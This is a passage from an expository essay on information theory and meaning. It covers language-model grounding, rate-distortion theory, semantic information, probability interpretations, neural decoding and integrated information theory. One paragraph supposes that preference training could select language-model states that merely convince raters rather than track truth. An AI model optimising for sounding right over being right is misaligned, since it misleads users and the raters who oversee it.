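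For words like "snow", the relations between words have to match something outside the text. A code-breaker can work out which symbol in a coded message stands for "snow" from how it combines with the others, but only by comparing the message with a known language. In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers tried something similar with pictures. They took vectors from one model trained on images and another trained on text, and compared only the distances within each set. For small sets of categories, they could often match the pictures to the right words without any labelled examples. Similarities between words therefore contain clues to how things look. But Schnaus and colleagues had the pictures, and they assumed that similar-looking things should go with similar words. Without such an assumption, one can map the same pattern of relations onto any large enough collection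 of things.

### From text to the world

A model trained only on text can still carry information about the world. People saw snow and wrote about it, and the model learned from what they wrote. By the data-processing inequality, the model cannot learn more about snow this way than the texts contain, but they contain a great deal. As with the neurons that respond to faces, though, if a state means whatever shares the most information with it, the model's states would usually mean the texts rather than the snow.

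In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use teleosemantics to argue that a language model's states can refer to things in the world. On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected the state for doing so. They think training on people's preferences can meet both conditions. If raters reward true statements about snow, the states that help produce those statements acquire the function of carrying information about snow. They also think that predicting text may be enough in limited domains. On their view, a model doesn't need a camera or a body, and having one wouldn't be sufficient, since an image is only another set of numbers unless the states it produces have the right function.

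This argument has the same weakness as other theories based on functions. Raters often cannot check an answer, and may reward one that only sounds right. Training would then favour states that help to convince people, much as the function of the frog's detector may be to detect small moving things rather than food. Rewards that depend on running a program or checking a proof avoid this problem, but they connect the model with programs and proofs rather than with physical things such as snow.

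Even if the argument succeeds, it does not fully answer Bender and Koller, because a state inside a model could refer to snow without the model intending to tell anyone anything. The dispute is over both whether a model's states are about the world and whether its sentences express intentions, and evidence on the first question need not settle the second.

The first question can have different answers for the same model in different situations. Suppose a model is asked whether it is raining in Oslo. If it relies only on what it learned from text, it can at best estimate how likely rain is at this time of year, and its answer would be the same on a wet day as on a dry one. If it can consult a weather service, its answer depends on today's weather. If its training also rewarded such answers only when they were correct, then on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account its internal state can be about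 the rain in Oslo, and can be wrong about it.

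## What makes some information matter to its receiver?

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella in Oslo wants to know if it is raining, but doesn't need to know the exact size of the drops. Entropy and mutual information don't reflect this difference in importance, because they depend only on how probable the outcomes are. But the last part of Shannon's 1948 paper allows for what a receiver cares about.

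### What each error costs

Shannon was considering sources such as the voice, whose loudness can take any value within a range. An exact record of one such value would take infinitely many binary digits, more than any noisy channel can carry. Listeners don't need an exact record, so Shannon let the engineer choose a fidelity criterion, a rule for how bad it is to receive y when the source produced x. He argued that, for long messages, any reasonable criterion amounts to averaging a penalty d(x, y) over everything sent. For speech, the penalty might be the proportion of words that listeners misunderstand. Shannon remarked that the structure of the ear and brain implicitly determines a criterion for speech and music, and that experiments could in principle discover it.

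Engineers now call the average cost the distortion. Rate-distortion theory finds the fewest bits per outcome that can keep it down to a chosen level D:

R(D) = min I(X;Y), over all ways of reporting X whose average cost is at most D

Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, work this out for a source with two outcomes, where each error costs 1. If the rarer outcome has probability p, and D is no greater than p, then

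R(D) = H(p) − H(D)

Here H(p) is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p. For a fair coin reported with at most 10% errors, the answer is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per toss.

A thousand tosses therefore need only about 531 digits. The obvious method, reporting 800 tosses exactly and letting the receiver guess the other 200, half of them wrongly, takes 800 digits. Hamming's code, used in reverse, needs fewer digits for the same accuracy. Every sequence of seven tosses either matches one of the code's sixteen signals or differs from exactly one of them in a single place. The sender can identify that signal with four digits, and the receiver then has at most one toss in seven wrong. This method uses 0.571 digits per toss, with an average error rate of 12.5%. At that error rate, the obvious method would need 0.75 digits per toss, and the theoretical minimum is 0.456.

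The best code changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose each report from the clearing can carry 0.412 bits, as much as the original alarm call provides. The table compares the best code when both kinds of error have a weight of 1 with the best code when a missed predator has a weight of 4.

| Cost of a miss | Alarms | Missed predators | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
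| 1 | 20.3% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 37.4% | 0.6% | 13.0% | 13.6% |

(All the figures are percentages of observations.) The second code makes more errors, but nearly all of them do little harm. If each miss counts as a loss of 4, the second code's average loss is 0.155, while the first code's would be 0.268. An alarm also indicates a different probability of a predator under each code, 0.92 under the first and 0.65 under the second, although both codes provide the same number of bits.

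The penalty of 4 for a miss doesn't come from the mathematics. Engineers try to choose penalties that match what the receiver cares about, and they can choose badly. Cover and Thomas mention the common practice of measuring distortion by squaring the difference between the original sound wave and the received one. If the received wave is slightly late, this measure gives a large distortion, even though a listener would hear no difference.

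### Sweet spots

Philosophers who build on Dretske's work have mostly looked at how signals depend on the world, rather than at what a receiver can reconstruct from them. Martínez, in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, argues that they have therefore missed the part of Shannon's theory that explains when a signal is a representation. According to Martínez, representations occur where a graph of R(D) has a "sweet spot". Extra bits reduce errors greatly up to that point and much less beyond it.

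In Martínez's model, two kinds of predator come and go independently, and each is present half of the time. Each kind has five properties, one central property and four others that each match it 95% of the time. The receiver has to reconstruct all ten properties, and its error is the proportion it gets wrong. With no signal, it gets half of them wrong. With two bits, the sender can report whether most of each kind's properties are present. If the receiver then assumes that all five are present or all five absent, it gets only about 4% wrong. An exact description of all ten properties takes 4.29 bits, so eliminating the remaining errors takes another 2.29 bits, more than it took to reduce the error from 50% to 4%.

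On this account, a signal is a representation if there is a sweet spot and the signal belongs to a code that comes close to it. It is natural to say that each of the two bits represents a kind of predator. For a single coin toss, by contrast, there is no sweet spot because the benefit of extra bits changes smoothly, so a signal about the toss doesn't count as a representation. Martínez counts this result in the theory's favour, because many philosophers see no point in talking about representation when a signal merely tracks one cue.

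Martínez also uses the model to explain why representations typically combine many cues. If each bit depended on just one of the four noisy properties, about 6.7% of the properties would be wrong, so the code would miss the sweet spot. But a bit that depended only on the central property would do as well as the majority rule, again with about 4% wrong. So combining cues is necessary only if the sender can't observe a central one.

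A more serious difficulty is that the sweet spot depends on how bad each error is for the receiver. Martínez points out that if only one property of each predator matters to the animal, the graph looks like the one for a coin and the sweet spot disappears. The sweet spot also depends on which states we list. The alarm call in the clearing has none if the list is "predator" and "no predator", but it might have one if we described predators by shape, sound and smell and counted errors about each.

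In *The information-processing perspective on representation* (2025), Martínez reports a related objection from a reviewer, that if theorists may choose the distortion measure freely, every system is efficient under some choice. He answers that we need an educated guess about a system's biological goals to tell whether it is efficient, and he accepts that this makes his theory a version of teleosemantics. The answer is reasonable, but it means that a graph of R(D) can reveal a representation only after the system's biological function has determined the distortion measure.

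The later paper adds the simplicity of encoding and decoding as a third consideration. Suppose someone is deciding whether there is a car in a scene. By the data-processing inequality, later stages of the visual system can't carry more information about the car than the retina does. Yet neuroscientists usually say that the later stages represent the car, because a simple decoder can read its presence from their activity. Martínez takes this as evidence that the brain gives up some accuracy to make its signals easier to use.

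### Information needed to stay in existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use survival to decide which information matters. They object to measures based on a goal that an outside scientist assigns to a system. They also want to avoid relying on evolutionary history, so that the theory can apply to robots and the first cells.

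Their method starts by dividing the world into a system X and its environment Y. The scientist specifies how probable each combination of their states is at the start, and picks a later time at which to examine the system. The next step is to measure how well the system has maintained itself by then. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this its viability, and define it as minus the entropy of the system's state:

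V = −H(X at the later time)

They choose entropy because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium. If the probability is spread over a great many arrangements, the bacterium is unlikely to be alive.

They then imagine scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment. A full scrambling pairs systems with environments at random, so the probability of each pair is p(x)p(y). The resulting fall in viability is the value of the information. If we moved rocks to other fields at random, they would last just as long as before, so a rock's information about its surroundings has almost no value. But birds that have hidden food for the winter would often starve if we moved them to other forests.

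To find out which bits matter, Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider partial scramblings, which make the system unable to distinguish certain states of its environment. They look for the one that preserves the least mutual information while leaving the system's viability unchanged. They count the mutual information that remains as semantic information. The content of a system's state is then the probability, after this scrambling, of each state of the environment given the system's state.

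In their example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, at place 3, and can eat the food from one place away. It knows exactly where the food is, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about it. But if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't matter which of the three it is. Scrambling those differences leaves three possibilities with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, or 1.37 bits. If the agent's internal state originally picked out place 2, its content after the scrambling is that the food is equally likely to be in 2, 3 or 4.

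Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this trade-off between information and viability to the one in rate-distortion theory. They concede that the scientist still has to choose the measure of viability. They defend their own choice, low entropy, on the grounds that it applies to any physical system and that a system usually has to exist to achieve anything else. But low entropy is an imperfect measure of staying alive. As they note, humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so the measure doesn't require a system to remain the same kind of thing.

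### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager. The forager moves across a plane at a constant speed, burning fuel as it goes, and dies when the fuel runs out. Food appears at random places and later decays. The forager can detect food within a distance R and collect it within a shorter distance r. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and moves straight ahead until it collects some.

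Sowinski and colleagues measured viability by the forager's average lifetime instead of by entropy. They scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. At noise level η, the direction it takes is off by a random angle of up to 180° × η on either side, so a forager with η = 1 sets off in a completely random direction. Each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits about the direction of the food. The researchers simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

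A little noise hardly mattered, but above a critical level the average lifetime fell steeply. This level depends only on the two distances:

critical η = (1/π) arcsin (r/R)

Suppose the forager can detect food twice as far away as it can collect it. It will then reach food first detected at the limit of its range if its aim is off by no more than 30°. The critical noise level is therefore 30/180, or 1/6, which corresponds to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. With less information, the forager sometimes misses its target. The threshold does not depend on how fast the forager moves or burns fuel, and it was the same for foragers that searched in other ways, such as wandering at random.

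Sowinski and colleagues take this threshold to be the minimum information the forager needs to live about as long as it would with a perfect sensor. But even below the critical noise level, slight errors of aim make its path a little longer and so shorten its lifetime slightly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss of viability, so it would count the bits above the threshold as semantic too. The threshold marks a large change in how useful each bit is, but treating it as the boundary of meaning requires deciding how much loss to tolerate.

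### Content or importance?

The theory helps with two problems that mutual information leaves unsolved. One is how much detail to include in a state's content. If we ignore the small losses from longer paths, the forager's state is about food within 30° of a certain direction, and finer differences are left out because they do not affect its survival. The other is which of two things has information about the other. A bacterium can have semantic information about the nutrients around it even if they have none about the bacterium, because only the bacterium's viability is relevant.

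The theory is less successful with error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, and their example is a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. But the bacterium's internal state may track the food perfectly, in which case the fault is in how it uses the information. And a false alarm does not give an animal's information negative value if alarm calls help on average. The theory also has the same trouble with single mistakes as Skyrms's vectors, because it treats the content of a state as a list of probabilities, which usually leaves several states of the environment possible.

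Usefulness also does not always determine a single content. Suppose a bird remembers two stores of food but needs only one to survive the winter. We could scramble its information about either store without affecting its survival, as long as we left the other alone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that there are then two equally good accounts of what its memory is about. It would be more natural to say the bird remembers both places.

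Many beliefs also make no difference to how long people live. An astronomer may believe that a distant star has a planet. If scrambling the correlation between this belief and the star would not shorten anyone's life, the belief contains no semantic information on this theory. Yet it has a definite content and may be false. One could reply that the astronomer's concepts get their contents from other uses that affect survival, but the theory would then need an account of how contents combine. The theory is more convincing as a measure of how important information is to an organism than as a general theory of what beliefs are about.

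### Engineering with meanings

In research on "semantic communication", much of it aimed at the next generation of mobile networks, engineers try to save capacity by sending only what the receiver needs. For example, a camera might send the features needed to recognise an object instead of every pixel.

Lu (2025), in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, replaces Shannon's costs with truth functions. A truth function T(y|x) gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a label y is true of a state x. "Adult" is fully true of everyone aged 18 or over and false of everyone else, while "elderly" becomes true gradually. Lu distinguishes how often people use a label from T(y), the average degree to which it is true. The information that the label provides about x is then

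log₂ ( T(y|x) / T(y) )

The truth functions come from definitions or from examples of how people use the labels, and the two sources can give very different scores. If we define the alarm call as true only when there is a predator, T(y) is 0.25, so a correct call scores 2 bits and a false one scores minus infinity. If we instead apply Lu's formula for learning a truth function to the animal's actual calls, the call is fully true when there is a predator and one-ninth true when there is none. The scores become +1.58 and −1.58 bits, which are the entries in Skyrms's vector for the call. A truth function learned from use includes the animal's mistakes, and to exclude them we must already know what the call should mean.

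Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, address how messages affect conduct, the highest of Weaver's three levels. They group expressions that have the same meaning, then group meanings for which the same action is best. They define "pragmatic entropy" as the entropy of these groups of meanings and prove versions of Shannon's coding theorems for it.

Suppose that hawks and snakes are each present in the clearing with probability 0.125, but never together. Suppose also that an observer has two words for "hawk" and uses them equally often.

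| What the receiver must recover | Possibilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The exact word | hawk (first word), hawk (second word), snake, neither | 1.186 |
| The meaning | hawk, snake, neither | 1.061 |
| The best action | climb, feed | 0.811 |

The saving in the second row depends on knowing that the two words mean the same thing, and the saving in the third depends on knowing that climbing is the best response to both animals. If snakes can follow the listener up the tree, the listener needs a different response to them, and the pragmatic entropy goes back up to 1.061 bits.

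## Do the probabilities belong to the world or to whoever describes it?

Niu and Zhang's three entropies differ because each uses a different list of outcomes. Shannon took such lists and their probabilities as given, but a philosopher who wants to explain minds with Shannon's theory has to say what the probabilities are and where they come from.

### Frequencies, tendencies and beliefs

Probabilities could be frequencies. On this view, the probability that a predator is present is 0.25 if one is present in a quarter of the moments in some long series. The entropy and the mutual information are then facts about the series, whatever anyone believes. But a single call has a probability only as a member of a series.

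The probabilities could instead be physical tendencies, or chances, such as the tendency of a radioactive atom to decay within the next hour, and a single event can have a chance. But suppose the laws of nature and the state of the wood at dawn settle whether a hawk will come at noon. Then the chance at dawn is 0 or 1, the entropy of the source is zero, and no alarm call provides any bits about the hawk. We can avoid this result by considering the tendencies of clearings of a certain kind and ignoring where the hawks are this morning, but then we have to choose the kind.

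Finally, probabilities could be degrees of belief. Suppose a resident of the wood thinks a predator is present with probability 0.25 and a newcomer thinks the probability is 0.5. Both know how reliable the caller is. A call raises the resident's probability to 0.75 and the newcomer's to 0.9. The caller's behaviour provides 0.412 bits for the resident, 0.531 for the newcomer, and none for an animal that can already see the whole clearing. On this interpretation, there is no further question about how much information the behaviour really provides.

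### Which class does a call belong to?

Frequencies seem to suit a theory of the mind best, because they exist whether or not anyone assigns them. But every event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in these classes can differ, which philosophers call the reference-class problem.

| | Calls | Predator present | Silences | Predator present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
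| South | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Whole wood | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

In the whole wood, predators are present 40% of the time, and 50% of the time when there is a call. In the north, they are present 62% of the time, but only 60% of the time when there is a call. A call in the north therefore raises the probability of a predator if we class it with all the calls in the wood, and lowers it if we class it with the other northern calls. Scarantino and Piccinini's theory gives opposite results, although all the counts are correct.

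Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help, because that class contains only this call, so the frequency of predators in it is 0 or 1. Sprevak (2020), in *Two Kinds of Information Processing in Cognition*, notes that Millikan discusses the problem for frequencies, while Shea treats the probabilities as chances without explaining what chances are.

The listener's situation can narrow the choice. An animal that hears calls from all over the wood, and cannot tell where they come from, can learn only the pooled frequencies. One that spends its life in the north can learn only the northern frequencies. This makes information relative to a receiver but not a matter of opinion, since where an animal lives and what it can hear are facts. Those facts may leave some choices open, such as how many years of calls to count.

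Degrees of belief are less suitable for a theory that uses information to explain minds. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, describe information as a possible bridge between the mental and the non-mental, because it seems to exist both inside and outside minds. If information depends on probabilities that only a mind can assign, we cannot explain the first minds by the information they received. Such a theory needs frequencies or chances, and it has to choose the reference class, the partition and the channel conditions without relying on anyone's beliefs.

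### Information as an abstract quantity

Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that it is a common mistake about grammar to speak of information as something that flows along wires and nerves. "Information" is an abstract noun, like "truth". In everyday use, it is what someone gets when they are informed of something, that is, when they come to know it.

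In Shannon's theory, "information" can refer to how much a source produces or to what it produces. The amount is how far one can compress the source's output. Timpson compares this to the size of a shoe, which is not a separate object from the shoe. What the source produces is a type of sequence. If the sender's machine prints ABBA and the receiver's then prints ABBA, there are two physical strings of one type. The type has no location, so it did not travel between the machines.

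This doesn't make information unreal. "Energy" is also an abstract noun, as Timpson says, and energy is a physical quantity. But Timpson denies that correlations alone explain why we say that an object contains information. In his view, tree rings contain information about past winters because someone who knows about the correlation can use the rings to learn about them. We therefore need the idea of knowledge to explain information, whereas Dretske hoped to explain knowledge by means of information.

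Timpson also doubts that ordinary facts have a definite amount of information. Dretske asked how much information there is in the fact that Edith is playing tennis. She might have gone jogging instead, but it is unclear whether that is one alternative or many, since she could have jogged in different places and at different speeds. Dretske replied that he needed only to compare the amount in the signal with the amount in the fact. Timpson answers that the comparison is not well defined if neither amount is. Dretske's final definition avoids this objection only because it doesn't use amounts.

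Manzotti (2025) argues in *A Deflationary Account of Information in Terms of Probability* that information does not fundamentally exist. Suppose Manzotti has agreed with Jane that anything left on his desk means he won't be home for dinner. If he is equally likely to come home or not, an empty desk provides 1 bit. If they have instead agreed on four equally likely messages (an empty desk, a yellow hat, a sweatshirt or a Spider-Man mug), the same empty desk provides 2 bits. No instrument could detect the difference by examining the desk. Manzotti concludes that we calculate information from our assumptions and never measure it.

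Manzotti next argues that only things with effects exist, and that information has none. A full description of a row of dominoes lets us predict how they will fall, and adding the number of bits they store doesn't change the prediction. He compares information to the Earth's centre of mass. The planet's particles exert all the force on a falling object, which moves as if something at the centre of mass were pulling it.

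He also rewrites the entropy formula as the logarithm of a product of probabilities. For outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, it becomes

H = (1/6) × log₂ (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 6) = 1.459 bits

The numbers in the brackets are the reciprocals of the probabilities, each repeated in proportion to how often its outcome occurs. Manzotti takes this to show that information is nothing more than probability. The calculation is correct, but Shannon's formula already contained only probabilities. Reducing one quantity to another also doesn't show that the first is unreal, since temperature is real even though it is an average of particles' energies.

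The empty desk shows that an amount of information is relative to a set of alternatives. Speed is also relative, yet a train's speed relative to the platform is an objective fact. The argument about effects is harder to assess. Rescorla's rats learned to fear a tone only if it changed the probability of a shock. Manzotti could say that the individual tones and shocks caused all the learning. That is true of each rat, but to explain why one group learned and another didn't, we have to mention the correlation.

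Manzotti doubts that objective probabilities exist, although he says his argument doesn't require this. If his argument holds and his doubt is also correct, information reduces to probability, and probability reduces to what somebody doesn't know, so minds could not be made from information.

### Realist replies

Some physicists think information must be physical because erasing it releases heat. Rolf Landauer's principle sets the minimum at kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Manzotti replies that the heat comes from resetting a physical device, whether or not we describe its states as information.

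Timpson poses a dilemma for Landauer's slogan "information is physical". If "information" is meant in Shannon's sense, the slogan means only that a quantity defined in physical terms is physical. If "information" means what people know and tell one another, the slogan is a controversial claim about minds and meaning, which physics has not established. Timpson (2006), in *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory*, also rejects attempts to use quantum information theory to show that the world is ultimately made of information.

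Another realist reply does not rely on probabilities. In *Correspondence Is Information*, Miłkowski argues that things carry information about each other when their structures correspond. Canaletto painted Warsaw's Castle Square in such detail that people could use his picture to rebuild houses that had been completely destroyed. On this view, the picture carried information about the houses even when nobody was using it.

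Miłkowski adapts a theory by Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman that sorts the items on each side into types and then looks for a mapping between the two classifications. In a painting of a building, for example, patches of paint could correspond to parts of the building, and their colours to the colours of the walls. Barwise and Seligman required an exact match, but Miłkowski allows items to belong to a type to some degree and the mapping to cover only some of them, so a slightly inaccurate picture still carries information.

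The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that anything resembles anything else in countless ways, which would make such correspondences trivial. Miłkowski accepts that there are many, and points out that one picture can carry several messages, as when a spy hides a face in a landscape. Once we settle how to classify the items, the correspondence is fixed. This makes information independent of anyone's beliefs about probabilities, but again raises the question of who or what selects the classification. A correspondence could also arise by chance. A painting of an imaginary square that happened to match Warsaw's would help the builders only if they had some reason to trust it.

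### What an experimenter can decode

Neuroscientists often say that brain activity carries information about a stimulus when they can work out the stimulus from the activity. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, asks for whom this is information. Heart cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so an experimenter could use them to estimate running speed, but it would be odd to say that the heart encodes it. Two of Brette's critics reply that the heart example would not be a reasonable analysis of a code. Brette answers that they haven't said what makes an analysis of the brain reasonable.

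De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) draw a similar distinction, between the experimenter as receiver and the cortex as receiver, in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* In one of their examples, a brain scanner divides V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, into small blocks of about 40,000 neurons each. A computer can combine slight differences between many blocks to tell the tilt of the lines someone is looking at. But neurons in V2, the next area, receive signals from only a small part of V1, so they may be unable to combine the blocks as the computer does.

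V1 also contains a map, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points on the retina. An experimenter can see from the map where a stimulus is. Other brain areas receive the neurons' signals, but not a picture of where those neurons lie. A patient known as DF has an intact map in V1 but is very poor at judging where objects are in relation to one another. Her brain damage may have affected later stages, so her case shows only that an intact map is not enough to make such judgements.

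De-Wit and colleagues conclude that there is no such thing as objective information, because information always depends on a receiver. They compare this to an encrypted message. Suppose the sender flips each binary digit of a message or leaves it alone, according to a random key. Each encrypted digit then provides 0 bits about the message to someone without the key and 1 bit to someone with it. But who has the key is a matter of fact, so both figures are objective, and the example shows only that information is relative to a receiver, not that it depends on opinion.

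Researchers can test which information the brain uses. In one study that de-Wit and colleagues describe, a computer could identify the shape someone was seeing from several brain areas, but its mistakes matched the person's in only one. In another, signals from V1 to a later area, V4, relied on fast rhythms, while signals in the other direction relied on slower ones. Stimulating V1 at the faster rhythm increased activity in V4, which is better evidence than a correlation. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* describes a way to study the information that stimulus, brain activity and behaviour share.

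Brette thinks it is misleading even to call the cortex a receiver. An experimenter decodes brain activity by turning it back into a description of the stimulus, but the brain does not do this, and if it did, something would have to read the description. The neuroscientist Randy Gallistel defends codes by arguing that an animal navigating by the sun must combine its intended direction with the sun's current direction to work out where the sun should be relative to its path, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette replies that this is how an observer would solve the problem, and the animal may solve it differently.

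However, a receiver does not have to read anything. In a thermostat, a temperature gauge controls a current, which switches a heater on or off. De-Wit and colleagues call the current information because it links the gauge to the heater. The heater only has to respond in a way that suits the temperature, which it can do without a description of it. This avoids an endless series of readers, but we need to know what the thermostat is for before we can say that a response suits the temperature.

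### Probabilities that the brain represents

The probabilities discussed so far concern how often a brain state occurs and what occurs with it. Sprevak points out that many neuroscientists also think brain states represent probabilities. On this view, a state might represent that there is a hawk with probability 0.6 and a harmless bird with probability 0.4, rather than simply that there is a hawk.

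Suppose this state occurs 30% of the time, and a hawk is present on 75% of those occasions. The surprisal of the state is 1.74 bits. Given the state, the entropy of the real probabilities that a hawk is present or absent is 0.811 bits, while the entropy of the probabilities that the state represents is 0.971 bits. Sprevak argues that even a perfect estimate by the brain would still be an estimate of a frequency or chance, not the frequency or chance itself. A brain can also assign a probability to something impossible, such as winning a lottery the person never entered.

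Researchers use both kinds of probability. One study found that coffee increases the entropy of the brain's resting activity, which depends on how often various states occur. Others measure a learner's remaining uncertainty about the hypotheses it represents. The neuroscientist Karl Friston says that living things minimise a quantity called free energy, and Sprevak finds two versions of this claim. One concerns how close a brain's represented probabilities come to those of an ideal reasoner, and the other concerns how likely an organism is to enter a physical state that would kill it. An organism can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as when an excellent reasoner dies in a sudden flood or a poor one survives in a safe place.

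Describing a brain as assigning probabilities presupposes that its states represent something, so the probabilities those states represent can't be what first gives them their content. The description isn't circular if we already have an account of how brain states represent anything.

### Information and experience

In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and an experienced aspect. He started from Shannon's idea of a state selected from a set of possibilities. For example, we can arrange colours in three dimensions by how similar they look, and the brain's processing of colour has a matching structure. Chalmers proposed that the experience and the brain process are two aspects of the same information.

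Physical differences count only if they have different effects. A light switch can be in many positions, but the lamp can only be on or off, so the switch has two states with respect to the lamp. Counting states this way requires no probabilities, but it depends on which effect we consider. Chalmers was also open to the idea that something as simple as a thermostat might have experiences.

The philosopher John Searle objected that information cannot explain consciousness because, apart from what conscious beings know, it exists only relative to an observer. Tree rings and winters are correlated, but only someone conscious can treat the rings as information. This objection works against explanations that rely on an observer's interpretation, but less well against Chalmers's switch, which would control the lamp in the same way if nobody were watching. Chalmers still has to explain why one set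 of differences, and not another, should correspond to an experience.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is an attempt to answer this without an observer. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. To calculate this, one imagines setting the system to each of its possible states equally often and seeing what follows. The equal probabilities come from this procedure, not from how often the system is normally in each state or from anyone's beliefs.

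Suppose a system has two units, each of which can be on or off. In one version, each unit copies the other's previous state. In another, each unit keeps its own state. In both, the system's present state determines its next state, so the mutual information between the present and next states is 2 bits. But cutting the connections between the units would disrupt only the first version, so only the first has integrated information.

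The theory's 2023 version also replaces Shannon's average. For the effect of a present state on a possible next state, it uses

p × log₂ (p / q)

Here p is the probability of the next state given the present one, and q is the next state's average probability over all the states one could set the system to. One then takes the next state with the highest value. If a unit copies another correctly 90% of the time, this gives 0.9 × log₂ (0.9 / 0.5), or 0.763 bits. The mutual information is only 0.531 bits, because it also includes the 10% of cases in which the copy is wrong. Tononi and his colleagues avoid averaging over possible states because the measure is supposed to hold from the system's own point of view, and a system is in only one state at a time.

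This answers part of Searle's objection, since the probabilities depend on how the units would behave and not on what an observer knows. The theory also removes the observer's choice of units and states by requiring the description that gives the most integrated information, but this rule is an assumption that needs independent support. Manzotti regards integrated information as a modern replacement for the immaterial mind. We can doubt its link with experience without going that far. The theory implies that even two units copying each other have a little consciousness. Their integrated information does not depend on an observer, but that is not evidence that they feel anything.
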